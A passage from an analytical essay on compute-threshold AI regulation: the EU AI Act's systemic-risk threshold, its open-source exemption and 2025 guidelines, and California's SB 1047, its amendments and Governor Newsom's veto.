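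The governments' rejection of two tiers is hard to reconcile with their concern for small companies. A single set of duties for every foundation model treats a start-up and OpenAI alike, whereas a high compute threshold exempts the start-up from the expensive duties. The position makes more sense if the governments feared that their own companies would soon exceed the threshold, or that any binding tier would expand.

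The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) attributes the paper largely to lobbying. Mistral's main lobbyist, Cédric O, had been France's secretary of state for digital affairs, and Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. This was unusual access for small companies (Mistral had 22 employees), and Aleph Alpha's lobbying papers made the same distinction between models and applications that Germany adopted. But the German economy ministry had its own reasons, including a fear of falling behind American competitors, so the meetings alone do not show who persuaded whom.

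### The December compromise

Negotiators had a provisional text on large models by 7 December. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relayed a report that models trained with more than 10^25 operations would automatically count as "systemic", while most open-source models would be exempt from the duties. A new AI Office inside the Commission could add other models using further criteria. The negotiators settled the rest of the Act late the following evening.

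The three governments therefore failed to prevent the two tiers or to secure self-regulation, but the binding duties covered far fewer models than Parliament had wanted. Corporate Europe Observatory complained that only transparency rules remained for most developers, and believed that GPT-4 was the only system then above the threshold. If so, the compute threshold spared Aleph Alpha the heavier duties, although the company had called compute counts useless for identifying risk.

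Both companies accepted the result. Aleph Alpha's chief executive, Jonas Andrulis, called the final version "fine", and Mensch told Le Monde that it was "perfectly manageable for us". Aleph Alpha (2023) had been more guarded in its first official reaction, welcoming the deal "moderately" but warning that undefined legal terms would create uncertainty, which small providers might find hardest to bear. An article in Verfassungsblog (2023), published before the final text was public, forecast that compliance would cost roughly 1 per cent of total development costs for models below the level of GPT-4 and Gemini, and argued that Mistral and Aleph Alpha could afford it.

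According to Bertuzzi (2025), by March 2025 Mensch thought the Act had been premature and too focused on technology, but was "in a workable state" and not Europe's biggest problem. That July Aleph Alpha signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, and MLex's *Aleph Alpha signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025) named Mistral among the companies that had said they would join. The two companies' conduct does little to support the 2023 claim that binding rules on models would make a European AI industry impossible, though the rules they accepted were lighter than the ones they had opposed.

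### From a count to a classification

The Act uses the phrase "general-purpose AI model" for what negotiators had called a foundation model. Under Article 51, such a model carries systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

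Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider should estimate its total compute before the main training run, since it has to reserve the chips in advance anyway. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explaining how it was calculated. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep tracking the total, including any further training after release.

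A provider that fails to notify the Commission risks a fine, and the Commission can classify its model anyway. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the annex that sets the criteria for this decision. They include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the amount of compute, test results, the number of users and the model's access to tools. A designated provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new, objective reasons.

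The Act uses designation to address the complaint that developers can get around a fixed compute threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that reusing an existing model to train a new one can reduce the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. They also find that a developer who uses 100 to 1,000 times more computation than usual to run a model, for instance by letting it make many attempts, can often reach the same performance with about a hundredth of the training compute. Ansari points out that the threshold excludes the computation used to run a model. A model trained with 10^24 operations could therefore perform like one trained with 10^26.

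The Commission can legally classify a model below the compute threshold as carrying systemic risk, but it has to find the model first. Providers below the threshold don't notify the Commission, so it depends on public tests, the scientific panel and its own inquiries. Designation also lacks some of the predictability that made a compute threshold attractive, since a small provider can't tell from its training compute whether the Commission will act.

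### What a provider would have to prove

The Act presumes that a large model has high-impact capabilities, but it makes no finding of fault. Its wording is narrower than opponents suggest when they say the presumption condemns a model for its size. The provider still bears the burden of proof.

The critics have a better case against inferring risk from capability. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, so a model with those capabilities receives the label before anyone has shown that it is dangerous. A provider can argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. However, the Commission's guidelines rule out the most obvious argument, that the provider has installed safeguards or plans to. The Commission treats safeguards as part of complying with the Act's duties, not as grounds for avoiding the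 classification. This is easy to defend for open-weight models, since users can remove the safeguards, but it is harsher on hosted models, whose providers keep control of them.

That leaves capability as the main ground for a rebuttal. Suppose a company plans a model for translating European languages and expects to use 1.2 × 10^25 operations. It would notify the Commission and attach forecasts of the model's scores on standard tests, showing that they fall well short of the leading models' scores. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the architecture, the number of parameters, the training data, the tools the model will use and how much text it can handle at once. The Commission then judges whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question, taking into account how far the total exceeds 10^25. The company would have a fair chance at 1.2 × 10^25, but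 the provider of a general-purpose model at ten times the threshold would need much stronger evidence.

The definition of high-impact capabilities helps this company because the Commission does not treat it as a fixed level. What counts as "most advanced" rises as better models appear, while the threshold stays at 10^25. A model that was among the best in 2024 could fall short of the definition in 2026 and still be above the threshold. The presumption is therefore likely to be wrong about more of the models just above the threshold each year, and each provider has to prove the error separately.

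The procedure also takes time. The duties apply as soon as the model meets the condition, and filing arguments does not suspend them. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, let it respond and give it access to the file. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the provider is free of the duties only from the day it learns of the decision, and must notify again if the facts change substantially. A company that expects to win may still have to do months of safety work while it waits, so some might reasonably decide that a rebuttal isn't worth the trouble.

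The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this procedure but doesn't name any provider that has used it. A provider could have tried without the public knowing, because the filings contain business secrets. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the list would not identify the providers whose arguments failed.

### The open-source exemption

The Act imposes fewer requirements on developers of open-source models that fall below the systemic-risk threshold. They do not have to write technical documentation for the authorities or separate documentation for companies that build on the model. Developers from outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. They must all still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data, because a model's weights reveal little about its training data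 or the developer's copyright compliance.

The exemption is narrower than the everyday meaning of "open source". The licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and how to use it. A research-only licence does not qualify, nor does one that requires separate permission above a certain number of users. Llama 3.1 falls outside the exemption for this reason alone, because its licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. The Commission does allow a licence to forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and does not discriminate.

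Developers also lose the exemption if they charge for the model. The Commission interprets charging broadly, to include offering the model free to academics but not to commercial users, and hosting it only on a site that carries advertising. Collecting users' personal data in return for access also counts, unless the developer needs the data strictly for security. This may trouble companies that give away weights as part of a larger business, but the rule concerns payment for the model itself, so they can still sell unrelated services without losing the exemption.

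No part of the open-source exemption applies once a model carries systemic risk. The Act exempts open models because they contribute to research and growth, and because publishing a model already provides much of the transparency the law requires. Neither reason justifies waiving the duties that come with systemic risk. Publishing a model's weights does not test whether it can help someone attack a power grid, and an exemption from testing would apply to the releases that nobody can recall.

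The documentation duties also return above the threshold, which is harder to explain because published weights are equally transparent on either side of it. The likely reason is that authorities need records of training and testing, which the weights do not contain, and need them more urgently when the stakes are higher. It is reasonable to ask developers of capable open models for documents on this basis, but it also means that the exemption for smaller models rests more on their lower risk than on the transparency cited in the Act.

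### The 2025 guidelines

By 2025 smaller developers also worried about whether their models counted as general-purpose at all. The Commission addressed this in its guidelines of 18 July with another compute threshold. Its indicative criterion is that a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

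The Commission had asked in a consultation that spring whether compute was the best available measure of generality and capability. FIZ Karlsruhe, a German non-profit research institute, answered no and warned against making it the sole criterion. The Commission conceded that compute was "an imperfect proxy" but kept it because developers can estimate it easily, and said it might consider test results later. It also allowed exceptions. A model trained with 10^24 operations only to play chess or transcribe speech does not count as general-purpose, while an unusually versatile model trained with fewer than 10^23 operations can.

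A model's size alone does not determine whether it crosses the threshold. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes eight reference models that the Commission's experts analysed. One has 3.8 billion parameters and took 7.5 × 10^22 operations, which puts it below the threshold. Another has only 1 billion parameters but took 6.5 × 10^23 operations, which puts it well above. The Commission had first proposed a lower threshold, but raised it in response to the objection about the burden on research. It had concluded that some of its original examples were research models from universities and non-profit groups, which it did not think the Act should cover.

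Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the "provider" legally responsible for the modified version only if the change is significant. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

Take a company that fine-tunes Llama 3.1 405B on 10 billion tokens of legal documents, adjusting all its parameters. By the standard estimate this takes

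6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^10) ≈ 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP

Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations, and the limit is a third of that, about 1.3 × 10^25. This is more than 500 times what the company used, so the company does not become the provider of a new model. To reach the limit, it would have to train on about 5.2 trillion tokens, a third of what Meta used. If Meta had not disclosed its total and the company could not estimate it, the limit would be a third of the 10^25 threshold, or 3.3 × 10^24, still more than 130 times what the company used.

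A company that exceeded the limit would take on the full duties for systemic risk, because Llama 3.1 405B was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. If the original model were below that threshold, the company would only have to document its own changes and the data it added. The Commission admits that few modifications today use a third of the original model's compute, and it describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. For nearly everyone who works on derivative models, the guidelines therefore answered the fear that fine-tuning would subject them to the Act's duties for model providers.

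The rule exempts some fine-tuning that measurably improves a model. Pistillo and Villalobos found a performance improvement of about 2 per cent once fine-tuning reached 14.4 per cent of the original compute, less than half the Commission's limit. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less compute still. The Commission justifies the rule partly by arguing that the original provider cannot foresee how modifications above the limit will change the risk. This suggests that it expects the original provider to foresee the effects of smaller ones, even though an open-weight developer has no say in what those will be. The guidelines therefore relieved people who modify open models, but left the developers of the largest ones to anticipate the effects of those modifications.

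None of this addressed the objection that the law should not depend on compute at all. The Commission now used compute to decide whether a model was general-purpose, whether it was presumed to carry systemic risk, and whether someone who modified a model counted as a new provider.

### The number in late 2026

The threshold for systemic risk is still 10^25. The consolidated text of the Act as of 27 July 2026 contains the original number, so the EU's simplification package of that summer did not change it. Parliament and the governments had expected the threshold to change. *Recital 111*, part of the Act's preamble, calls it an "initial threshold" that "should be adjusted over time" and supplemented with tests of capability. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when necessary through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block.

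In 2025 the European Commission said that it might adjust the threshold or add others, and that its research service was studying how to classify models. There are arguments for moving the threshold in either direction. If it is meant to mark a fixed level of danger, more efficient training is a reason to lower it. But the Act's definition refers to the most advanced models, which are now far beyond those of 2023, and under that definition the argument for raising it is stronger. Leaving the threshold unchanged would avoid the choice but would not answer the critics' complaint about drift.

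Many more models exceed the threshold now than when the negotiators chose it. Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20, open and closed, at the end of 2024. Meta is the clearest case of an open-weight developer with a model above the threshold, because it published the figures for Llama 3.1 405B. A strong open model can still fall below it. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model of December 2024 had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. Not every developer publishes the figures needed for such an estimate.

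On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce duties that had already applied to providers for a year. During that year the AI Office had promised to work with companies that signed the code of practice, and to treat them as acting in good faith if they did not keep every commitment immediately. The Commission can now demand full compliance and impose fines. A provider that did not sign must show that it meets the duties in another way that the Commission finds adequate.

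Providers that put a model on the European market before 2 August 2025, including Meta with Llama 3.1 405B, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. By then Llama's weights will have been public for three years, and the safety work the Act requires will come too late to affect the decision to release them.

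## California's SB 1047 and the dispute over developers' culpability

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. It used the same threshold as Biden's order, 10^26 operations, but imposed much heavier duties and let the state's Attorney General sue developers who neglected them. It dealt more directly than Biden's order or the EU's AI Act with the question that most worried open-weight developers, which is when a developer is to blame for what a stranger does with its model.

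The state Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1 in May, according to Fortune (2024). The legislature approved a heavily amended text at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, as Gluck (2024) reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*.

### What the bill required

In its final form, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that computation cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The developer estimated this cost, which excluded salaries and data. From 2027 a state agency could change the operations threshold, but the dollar threshold would rise only with inflation.

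The cost condition was probably stricter. Heim and Koessler put the price of 10^26 operations at about $70 million, and at that rate a developer would have reached $100 million only at about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. Cloud prices include the provider's profit, which would bring the two conditions closer together.

Before training a covered model, the developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe when the developer would shut the model down and how it would test for dangerous abilities, including those that other people might add or unlock later. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the Attorney General the full version on request.

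The bill required a developer to assess, before release, whether the model could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, and to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The developer also had to take reasonable care to install safeguards, and could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. It had to report any safety incident within 72 hours and, from 2026, undergo an independent audit every year.

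The bill set a high bar for critical harm. The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model acting with little supervision, if a human who did the same would have committed a serious crime. Other grave harms of comparable severity also counted, but harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not.

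### Derivative models

Under SB 1047, someone who fine-tuned a covered model became the developer of a new one only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Anyone who fine-tuned a model below either threshold had none of a developer's duties. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, which was itself too small for the bill to cover, 3 × 10^25 operations would mean fine-tuning on about 12 trillion tokens, nearly four-fifths of the amount Meta used to train the original. The European Commission later set its threshold at one third of the original model's training compute, which gives almost the same figure, 3.3 × 10^25, for a model trained with 10^26 operations.

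The original developer remained responsible for lightly modified copies of its model. Its duties to report incidents and keep a shutdown capability applied only to copies it controlled, but its duty to take reasonable care over safeguards extended to all "covered model derivatives", including those made by strangers. This broader duty mattered more to open-weight developers than the shutdown rule, which drew most of the attention.

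The bill's definition of a derivative included a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excluded a copy whose safeguards someone had removed for a few thousand dollars. The gap was probably a drafting mistake, because the bill required developers to test for the risks of later modifications, which it defined to include both fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. If the bill had become law, a court might have had to decide whether to follow the literal reading.

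### The case against blaming the developer

One objection to SB 1047 is that it singled out developers for their scale and then held them responsible for crimes that other people committed. For example, a company might train a large model and publish the weights, and months later a stranger might strip out the safeguards and use the model to help attack a hospital network. The stranger planned and committed the crime, and the company knew nothing about it and could not have stopped it. The state could still sue the company, but only because its training run was above a threshold. A smaller company whose model would have helped the attacker just as much would face no such suit.

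In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024), a partner at a16z speaking for the firm, compared the bill to blaming a carmaker for accidents in cars that their drivers had modified, and called for "zero liability at the model layer". In *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, the technology industry group Chamber of Progress likened the bill to prosecuting Ford because bank robbers had used a Mustang. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024) wrote in a Fortune opinion article that no developer could predict every use of a model, and that developers held liable would therefore "pull back and act defensively".

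Andrew Ng, who had urged lawmakers in 2023 to regulate applications rather than the technology, also opposed the bill. So did Meta, which had a lot at stake because it published the weights of its largest models. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported opponents' fear that companies like Meta would close their models to reduce their liability, leaving start-ups that could not afford to train a model with nothing to build on.

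OpenAI objected on different grounds. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener on 21 August that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*. Kwon also argued that rules on weapons risks were a matter of national security and belonged at the federal level. A company can hold that view and still think developers should answer for misuse, so the letter does little to support Midha's argument.

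Some of the critics' descriptions of the bill were wrong. Midha claimed that developers would have to prove that nobody could possibly use their models for harm. Lovely points out in *Lies and deception* that the text at the time required "reasonable assurance" and said this did not mean certainty. Li wrote that the bill regulated models that exceeded either a compute threshold or a cost of $100 million, but a model had to exceed both. In *Dear Fei-Fei*, an open letter to Li, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that her account of developers' liability did not match the bill as he understood it. He also complained that she had offered too little as an alternative.

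The comparison with cars is better, but it omits that courts sometimes hold manufacturers responsible for misuse or alterations they should have foreseen. Whether courts should do the same for AI developers depends on what a developer can do about misuse. In a letter to the legislature on 23 July, Anthropic (2024), which makes the Claude models, agreed that no court should blame a laptop maker because a terrorist planned an attack on its machine, since the maker has no realistic way to prevent that. But it argued that an AI developer can train a model to refuse to take part in destructive acts, and therefore has a duty to investigate catastrophic uses and take reasonable measures against them.

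Anthropic's argument works well for hosted models. It is weaker for open weights, because users can remove the training that makes a model refuse, which makes the published model more like the laptop. But a developer of open weights can test before release whether the model would give an attacker much help, and keep the weights private if it would, which laptop makers can't do in practice. The culpability objection is therefore stronger when a developer tested carefully and found nothing alarming than when it published without testing.

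### Coverage, care, causation and liability

The complaint that the bill punished size conflates four legal questions. Coverage determines which developers must follow the rules, and the standard of care determines how careful they must be. Causation is the link between a developer's conduct and the harm, and liability is what the developer must then pay or do.

The bill tied coverage directly to compute. A developer below 10^26 operations had none of the bill's safety duties, however dangerous its model was.

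SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care and listed four considerations for judging whether they had: the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of developers of "comparably powerful models", and how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risks. None of the four was conclusive. The standard of care was not tied to an operation count, and a very large training run was not evidence of carelessness. However, because the comparison was with developers of similarly powerful models, leading companies would have judged themselves against one another.

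Causation did not depend on compute in most cases either. The Attorney General would have had to show that the model caused or materially enabled the harm. The exception was fine-tuning, where the bill used the number of computing operations and their cost to decide whose model it was. Anyone whose fine-tuning run exceeded both limits would have become a developer in their own right.

Under SB 1047, a court could fine a developer up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30 per cent for later ones. If the computing cost $100 million, the maximum fines would be $10 million and $30 million. The size of the training run therefore determined the maximum fine, but not whether a developer was guilty. The EU's fines similarly rise with a company's turnover, which measures what the company can afford. Training cost may be a poor measure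 of this for a start-up that has spent most of its money on computing.

### Two developers and the same misuse

Two hypothetical companies, Alder and Birch, each pay $1 million for every 10^24 operations. Alder trains a model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations for $110 million, and Birch trains one with 0.9 × 10^26 for $90 million. Both publish their weights after running a few tests on the finished models. Neither checks what its model can do without its safeguards, although their competitors routinely do. A criminal strips the safeguards from each model at little cost and uses precise instructions from it to attack a power company. Each attack destroys $600 million of equipment.

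Under the bill as passed, Alder would have had to write and publish a protocol, test the model, hire an auditor and send the Attorney General a statement of compliance within 30 days of release. Because Alder did not control the criminal's copy, it would not have had to shut that copy down after the attack, and it probably would not have had to report the incident.

The Attorney General could then have sued Alder for failing to take reasonable care, with the missing test as the main evidence. The penalty for a first violation could have reached $11 million. The bill also let the Attorney General seek monetary and punitive damages, with no cap on either, and did not specify whose losses the monetary damages would cover. Alder could have answered that the instructions were already public, or that running the test would not have changed its decision to publish. It could also have pointed to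 the gap in the definition of a derivative, and the state would have replied that the original model had materially enabled the attack.

The bill would have imposed no duties on Birch. It could have skipped the protocol, the audit and the tests, and the state could not have fined it under the bill after the attack.

Ordinary negligence law makes no such distinction. The power companies could sue both developers, and would have to prove that each developer owed them a duty of care, acted unreasonably, and thereby caused the damage. Causation would be the hardest to prove, because a third party's deliberate crime can break the chain of causation unless the defendant should have foreseen it. In 2024, courts had not settled whether a developer that publishes a model's weights is liable for such a crime. If the power companies won, each developer could owe up to the full $600 million, far more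 than Alder's maximum penalty.

The bill preserved these claims by stating that its duties added to those in other laws. It might also have made Alder easier to sue. California courts can presume negligence when a defendant violates a statute and the violation causes the kind of injury the statute is meant to prevent. If Alder had never written a protocol, and a protocol would have led it to run the missing test, the power company could have cited that violation to seek the presumption. The company harmed by Birch's model could not have done so.

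The critics are right that Alder and Birch behaved identically and that the state would have pursued only Alder. But Alder's size alone would not have made it liable. If Alder had tested thoroughly, found little danger and published, it could have defended itself by showing reasonable care, even though the same criminal caused the same damage. The unfairness lies in letting Birch off, and the obvious remedy is to extend the duty to Birch, which is the opposite of what a16z wanted.

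### New liability or existing law

Wiener and a16z also disagreed about whether the bill added to developers' existing liability. On 1 July Wiener (2024) wrote to a16z and Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, that anyone harmed by a model can already sue its developer, large or small. He argued that the bill's liability was "profoundly smaller and more narrow" because only the Attorney General could sue, and only over covered models.

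a16z (2024) replied in a legal letter on 2 August that software contracts limit what users can claim, and that courts often bar negligence claims for purely financial loss. This is correct, but it does not help much with the harms in the bill. A contract with a user does not usually bind a stranger whom the user injures, and the rule on financial loss does not block claims for death, injury or destroyed property.

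The firm had the stronger argument about whether the liability was new. The bill added penalties, audits and court orders to existing law and replaced none of it. Wiener's comparison is accurate that the bill's liability was narrower in who could sue and over what, but the bill could still only increase a covered developer's total exposure. Midha's proposal of zero liability for models would have reduced existing liability, protecting even a developer that knew of a serious danger and published its model anyway.

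### Testing before release

Supporters answered the culpability objection by arguing that only the developer can look for dangerous abilities before anyone else has the model. Wiener described the bill as mainly a requirement to test before release, which the largest laboratories had already promised to do. In a letter to Representative Zoe Lofgren on 11 August, Wiener (2024) added that the public should not have to depend on unenforceable promises. Bengio (2024), one of the most cited researchers in AI, called the bill "a positive and reasonable step".

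The critics answered that nobody yet knew how to do the tests properly. a16z wrote that developers and auditors had no standard measures of AI safety to use. Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, argued that the standards the bill relied on did not yet exist. Anthropic, which supported the bill's purpose, conceded much of this. Its own safety policy was less than a year old, and the company had found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product. Anthropic also thought it impractical to describe every test in detail before a training run that might last months.

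Wiener pointed to the companies' commitments at an international summit in Seoul and to draft guidance from the federal standards institute. He argued that a legislature that waits for complete standards will never act. The bill's test of reasonable care supports his argument, because it compares a developer with others working at the same time without requiring a perfect method. But the critics' reply still has force for open weights, because a developer has to guess what thousands of strangers will do to the model with tools that may not exist yet, and it cannot change the published copies if it guesses wrong.

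The supporters' argument also doesn't explain the choice of threshold. Birch was just as able as Alder to test its model before release, and nobody else could have done it in Birch's place. The argument therefore supports duties on developers in general. To justify limiting those duties to the largest developers, supporters must also claim that dangerous abilities are more likely above the threshold, or that smaller companies cannot afford to comply.

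Wiener made the first of these claims in his July letter. He wrote that no publicly released model had yet reached 10^26 operations and that testers had already checked existing models for highly hazardous abilities. This explains the threshold better than Biden's order did, since it separated models that people had examined from those that nobody had seen. But it described the situation in 2024, and a later model with better algorithms could have been more capable than anything the testers had checked while staying below the threshold.

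### How the text changed

Between March and August the bill's author and the legislature rewrote most of the provisions that critics had attacked.

| Provision | Earlier text | Text as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Covered models | 10^26 operations, or similar expected performance; no minimum cost | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million |
| Fine-tuning that creates a new covered model | At least 3 × 10^25 operations; no minimum cost | At least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million |
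| Shutdown capability | All covered models, plus derivatives the developer controls | Training, and only the models and derivatives the developer controls |
| Annual statement on risks | Certification "under penalty of perjury" | Statement of compliance signed by a senior officer |
| Standard for safety measures | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Penalties on developers for safety breaches | Possible without any harm | Only after harm, or with an imminent threat to public safety |
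| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing state agency, with a Board of Frontier Models |

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the March version, describes a definition with no minimum cost. By mid-June, Wiener had made the first change, a $100 million minimum, which he wrote was meant to avoid covering start-ups by accident. The final text also lacks the clause on similar performance, which would have covered efficient models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Removing that clause made the bill more predictable for small developers and easier to get around.

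Midha dismissed the cost floor as having the same flaw as the operation count. He argued that better algorithms would soon match the abilities of a 10^26 model with far less computation, so the threshold would cover many more companies. His prediction about algorithms is plausible but implies the opposite, since a model that needs less computation falls below the threshold. Cheaper chips could bring small companies up to 10^26 operations, but the cost floor would then exempt them. As prices fell, $100 million would have bought more operations, raising the effective threshold.

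a16z's lawyers called the floor "largely meaningless" because several start-ups had raised more than $100 million to train models. A start-up's funding usually has to pay for staff and several models, though, and the floor applied to the computing for one. The letter also counted three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations as a sign of how fast coverage would grow. That number applied only to the fine-tuning of a model that was already covered, and the three had reached it in their own training.

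The fine-tuning rule gained its $10 million minimum in August. In July, Anthropic had asked for a minimum of $10 million or 10 per cent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. The two versions set the same minimum for a model that cost $100 million, but for one that cost $500 million, Anthropic's would have set it at $50 million. Carnegie Endowment (2024) reports Wiener's view that the $10 million figure reflected the concerns of the open-source community. Those concerns and Anthropic's request may both have contributed.

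The shutdown duty changed in at least two steps. Wiener wrote on 1 July that he had amended the bill to make "crystal clear" that the duty did not apply once a model had left the developer's possession. a16z replied in August that the text did not match this account, because the definition limited the duty to copies "controlled by" the developer only for derivatives, and not for the original covered model. The firm's reading was reasonable, and the final text includes the "controlled by" limit for both. It is unclear whether a16z's letter prompted this correction. Wiener told Lofgren that he had made several substantial changes in direct response to open-source developers.

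Li had feared that programmers would stop building on models that someone might delete. The bill's final wording removed that risk for downloaded copies, but companies using a hosted covered model could still have lost access if its developer shut it down.

The two sides also disagreed about the bill's perjury provision. Y Combinator organised a letter claiming that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Wiener called this categorically false, because perjury requires a deliberate lie and an honest mistake about a model does not qualify. a16z then argued more carefully that officers would have to swear to the size and likelihood of harms that nobody could measure, so they would list every imaginable risk to protect themselves and the state would learn very little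 from the statements. Anthropic asked for the word "perjury" to be removed because the bill did not need it. The final bill contains no criminal penalty for the statement.

The August amendments also dealt with the standard of care, penalties before harm and the new agency. In its July letter, Anthropic had asked the legislature to stop prescribing safety measures in a young field and to hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes. It objected that the state could seek large penalties when no harm had occurred, and proposed that courts consider the quality of a company's protocol when deciding whether it had taken reasonable care. It also asked the legislature to abolish the Frontier Model Division. Wiener credited the company when the amendments appeared, telling Zeff (2024), in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, that they addressed the core concerns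 of "Anthropic and many others in the industry".

The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", the standard in ordinary negligence law, meant that developers no longer had to vouch for even a probable result. They had to show only that they had acted sensibly. Wiener had written on 1 July that the state could sue only if a catastrophe followed a developer's failure, but three weeks later Anthropic was still objecting to penalties without harm. The new limit on penalties made Wiener's statement more accurate, though the final text still allowed the Attorney General to seek a court order before any harm, or a penalty for an imminent threat.

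Dropping the Frontier Model Division changed less than it appeared to, because its powers to adjust the operation thresholds and issue guidance went to the Government Operations Agency, subject to approval by a nine-member board that included someone from the open-source community. Anthropic had wanted the agency only to raise the threshold for covered models, but the bill let it "update" the number, which could have meant lowering it. The agency could also set binding rules for the annual audits. In a second letter, sent to Governor Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) warned that auditors might use these rules to bring back some of the pre-harm enforcement that the amendments had removed.

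In that letter Anthropic described the bill as "halfway" between its own proposal and the original. The legislature had not extended the 72-hour deadline for incident reports to 15 days, as the company had asked, or dropped the requirement that cloud providers check the identity of large customers. Anthropic still thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It approved of the rule that foundation model companies might share responsibility for foreseeable misuse, because this would give them a reason to make their safety measures work.

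The amendments did not win over all of the bill's opponents. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged on 19 August that the text had improved but still found "substantial problems with the underlying construct". OpenAI sent its letter of opposition two days later. No amendment could have met Midha's demand for zero liability, because even the mildest version of the bill was based on the idea that a developer could share the blame for a stranger's crime.

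## Governor Newsom's veto and the argument that size is not risk

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his message to the state Senate, he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that developers must adopt safety protocols and that "bad actors" should face severe consequences (Newsom, 2024). He also accepted that the state might have to act without Congress. He did not mention open-weight models or developers' liability for other people's actions, which the bill's critics had raised all summer.

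Newsom objected to the bill's trigger. He wrote that the key question was whether to base regulation on the cost and number of computations needed to develop a model, or on the system's actual risks "regardless of these factors". He gave several supporting claims, which need to be considered separately because some would justify a stricter law and others a weaker one.

### Small models and false security

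Newsom warned that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered. This is plausible. Biden's order had set a lower threshold for models trained on biological sequences for a similar reason. Distillation makes the warning more plausible, but if a small model gets its dangerous abilities from a large one, that is also a reason to examine the large one first.

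Taken alone, the claim that small models can also be dangerous supports wider coverage. A governor who learned that a dam inspection law left out some dangerous small dams would ask for more inspections, not cancel those of large dams. To justify a veto, Newsom needed to show that covering only large models was worse than covering none. His one reason was that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". For example, a hospital might stop checking its small models because it thought the state had dealt with AI safety. But Newsom gave no evidence that anybody would react this way, and the same objection would apply to most safety laws, since they cover only part of a danger.

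Newsom had a stronger case when he asked for a law that could adapt. No agency could lower the bill's $100 million cost threshold, so regulators could not have applied the law to a cheap specialised model, whatever the evidence of its risk. His criticism of the text was correct, but amending the bill to address it would have placed duties on the small developers whom many of the bill's opponents said they were defending.

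### Deployment and basic functions

Newsom also objected, correctly, that the bill did not take into account whether a system is used in a high-risk environment, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. A small model may help run an electrical grid while a very large one answers customers' questions about refunds. Whether the bill should have included these factors depends on the kind of harm it was meant to prevent.

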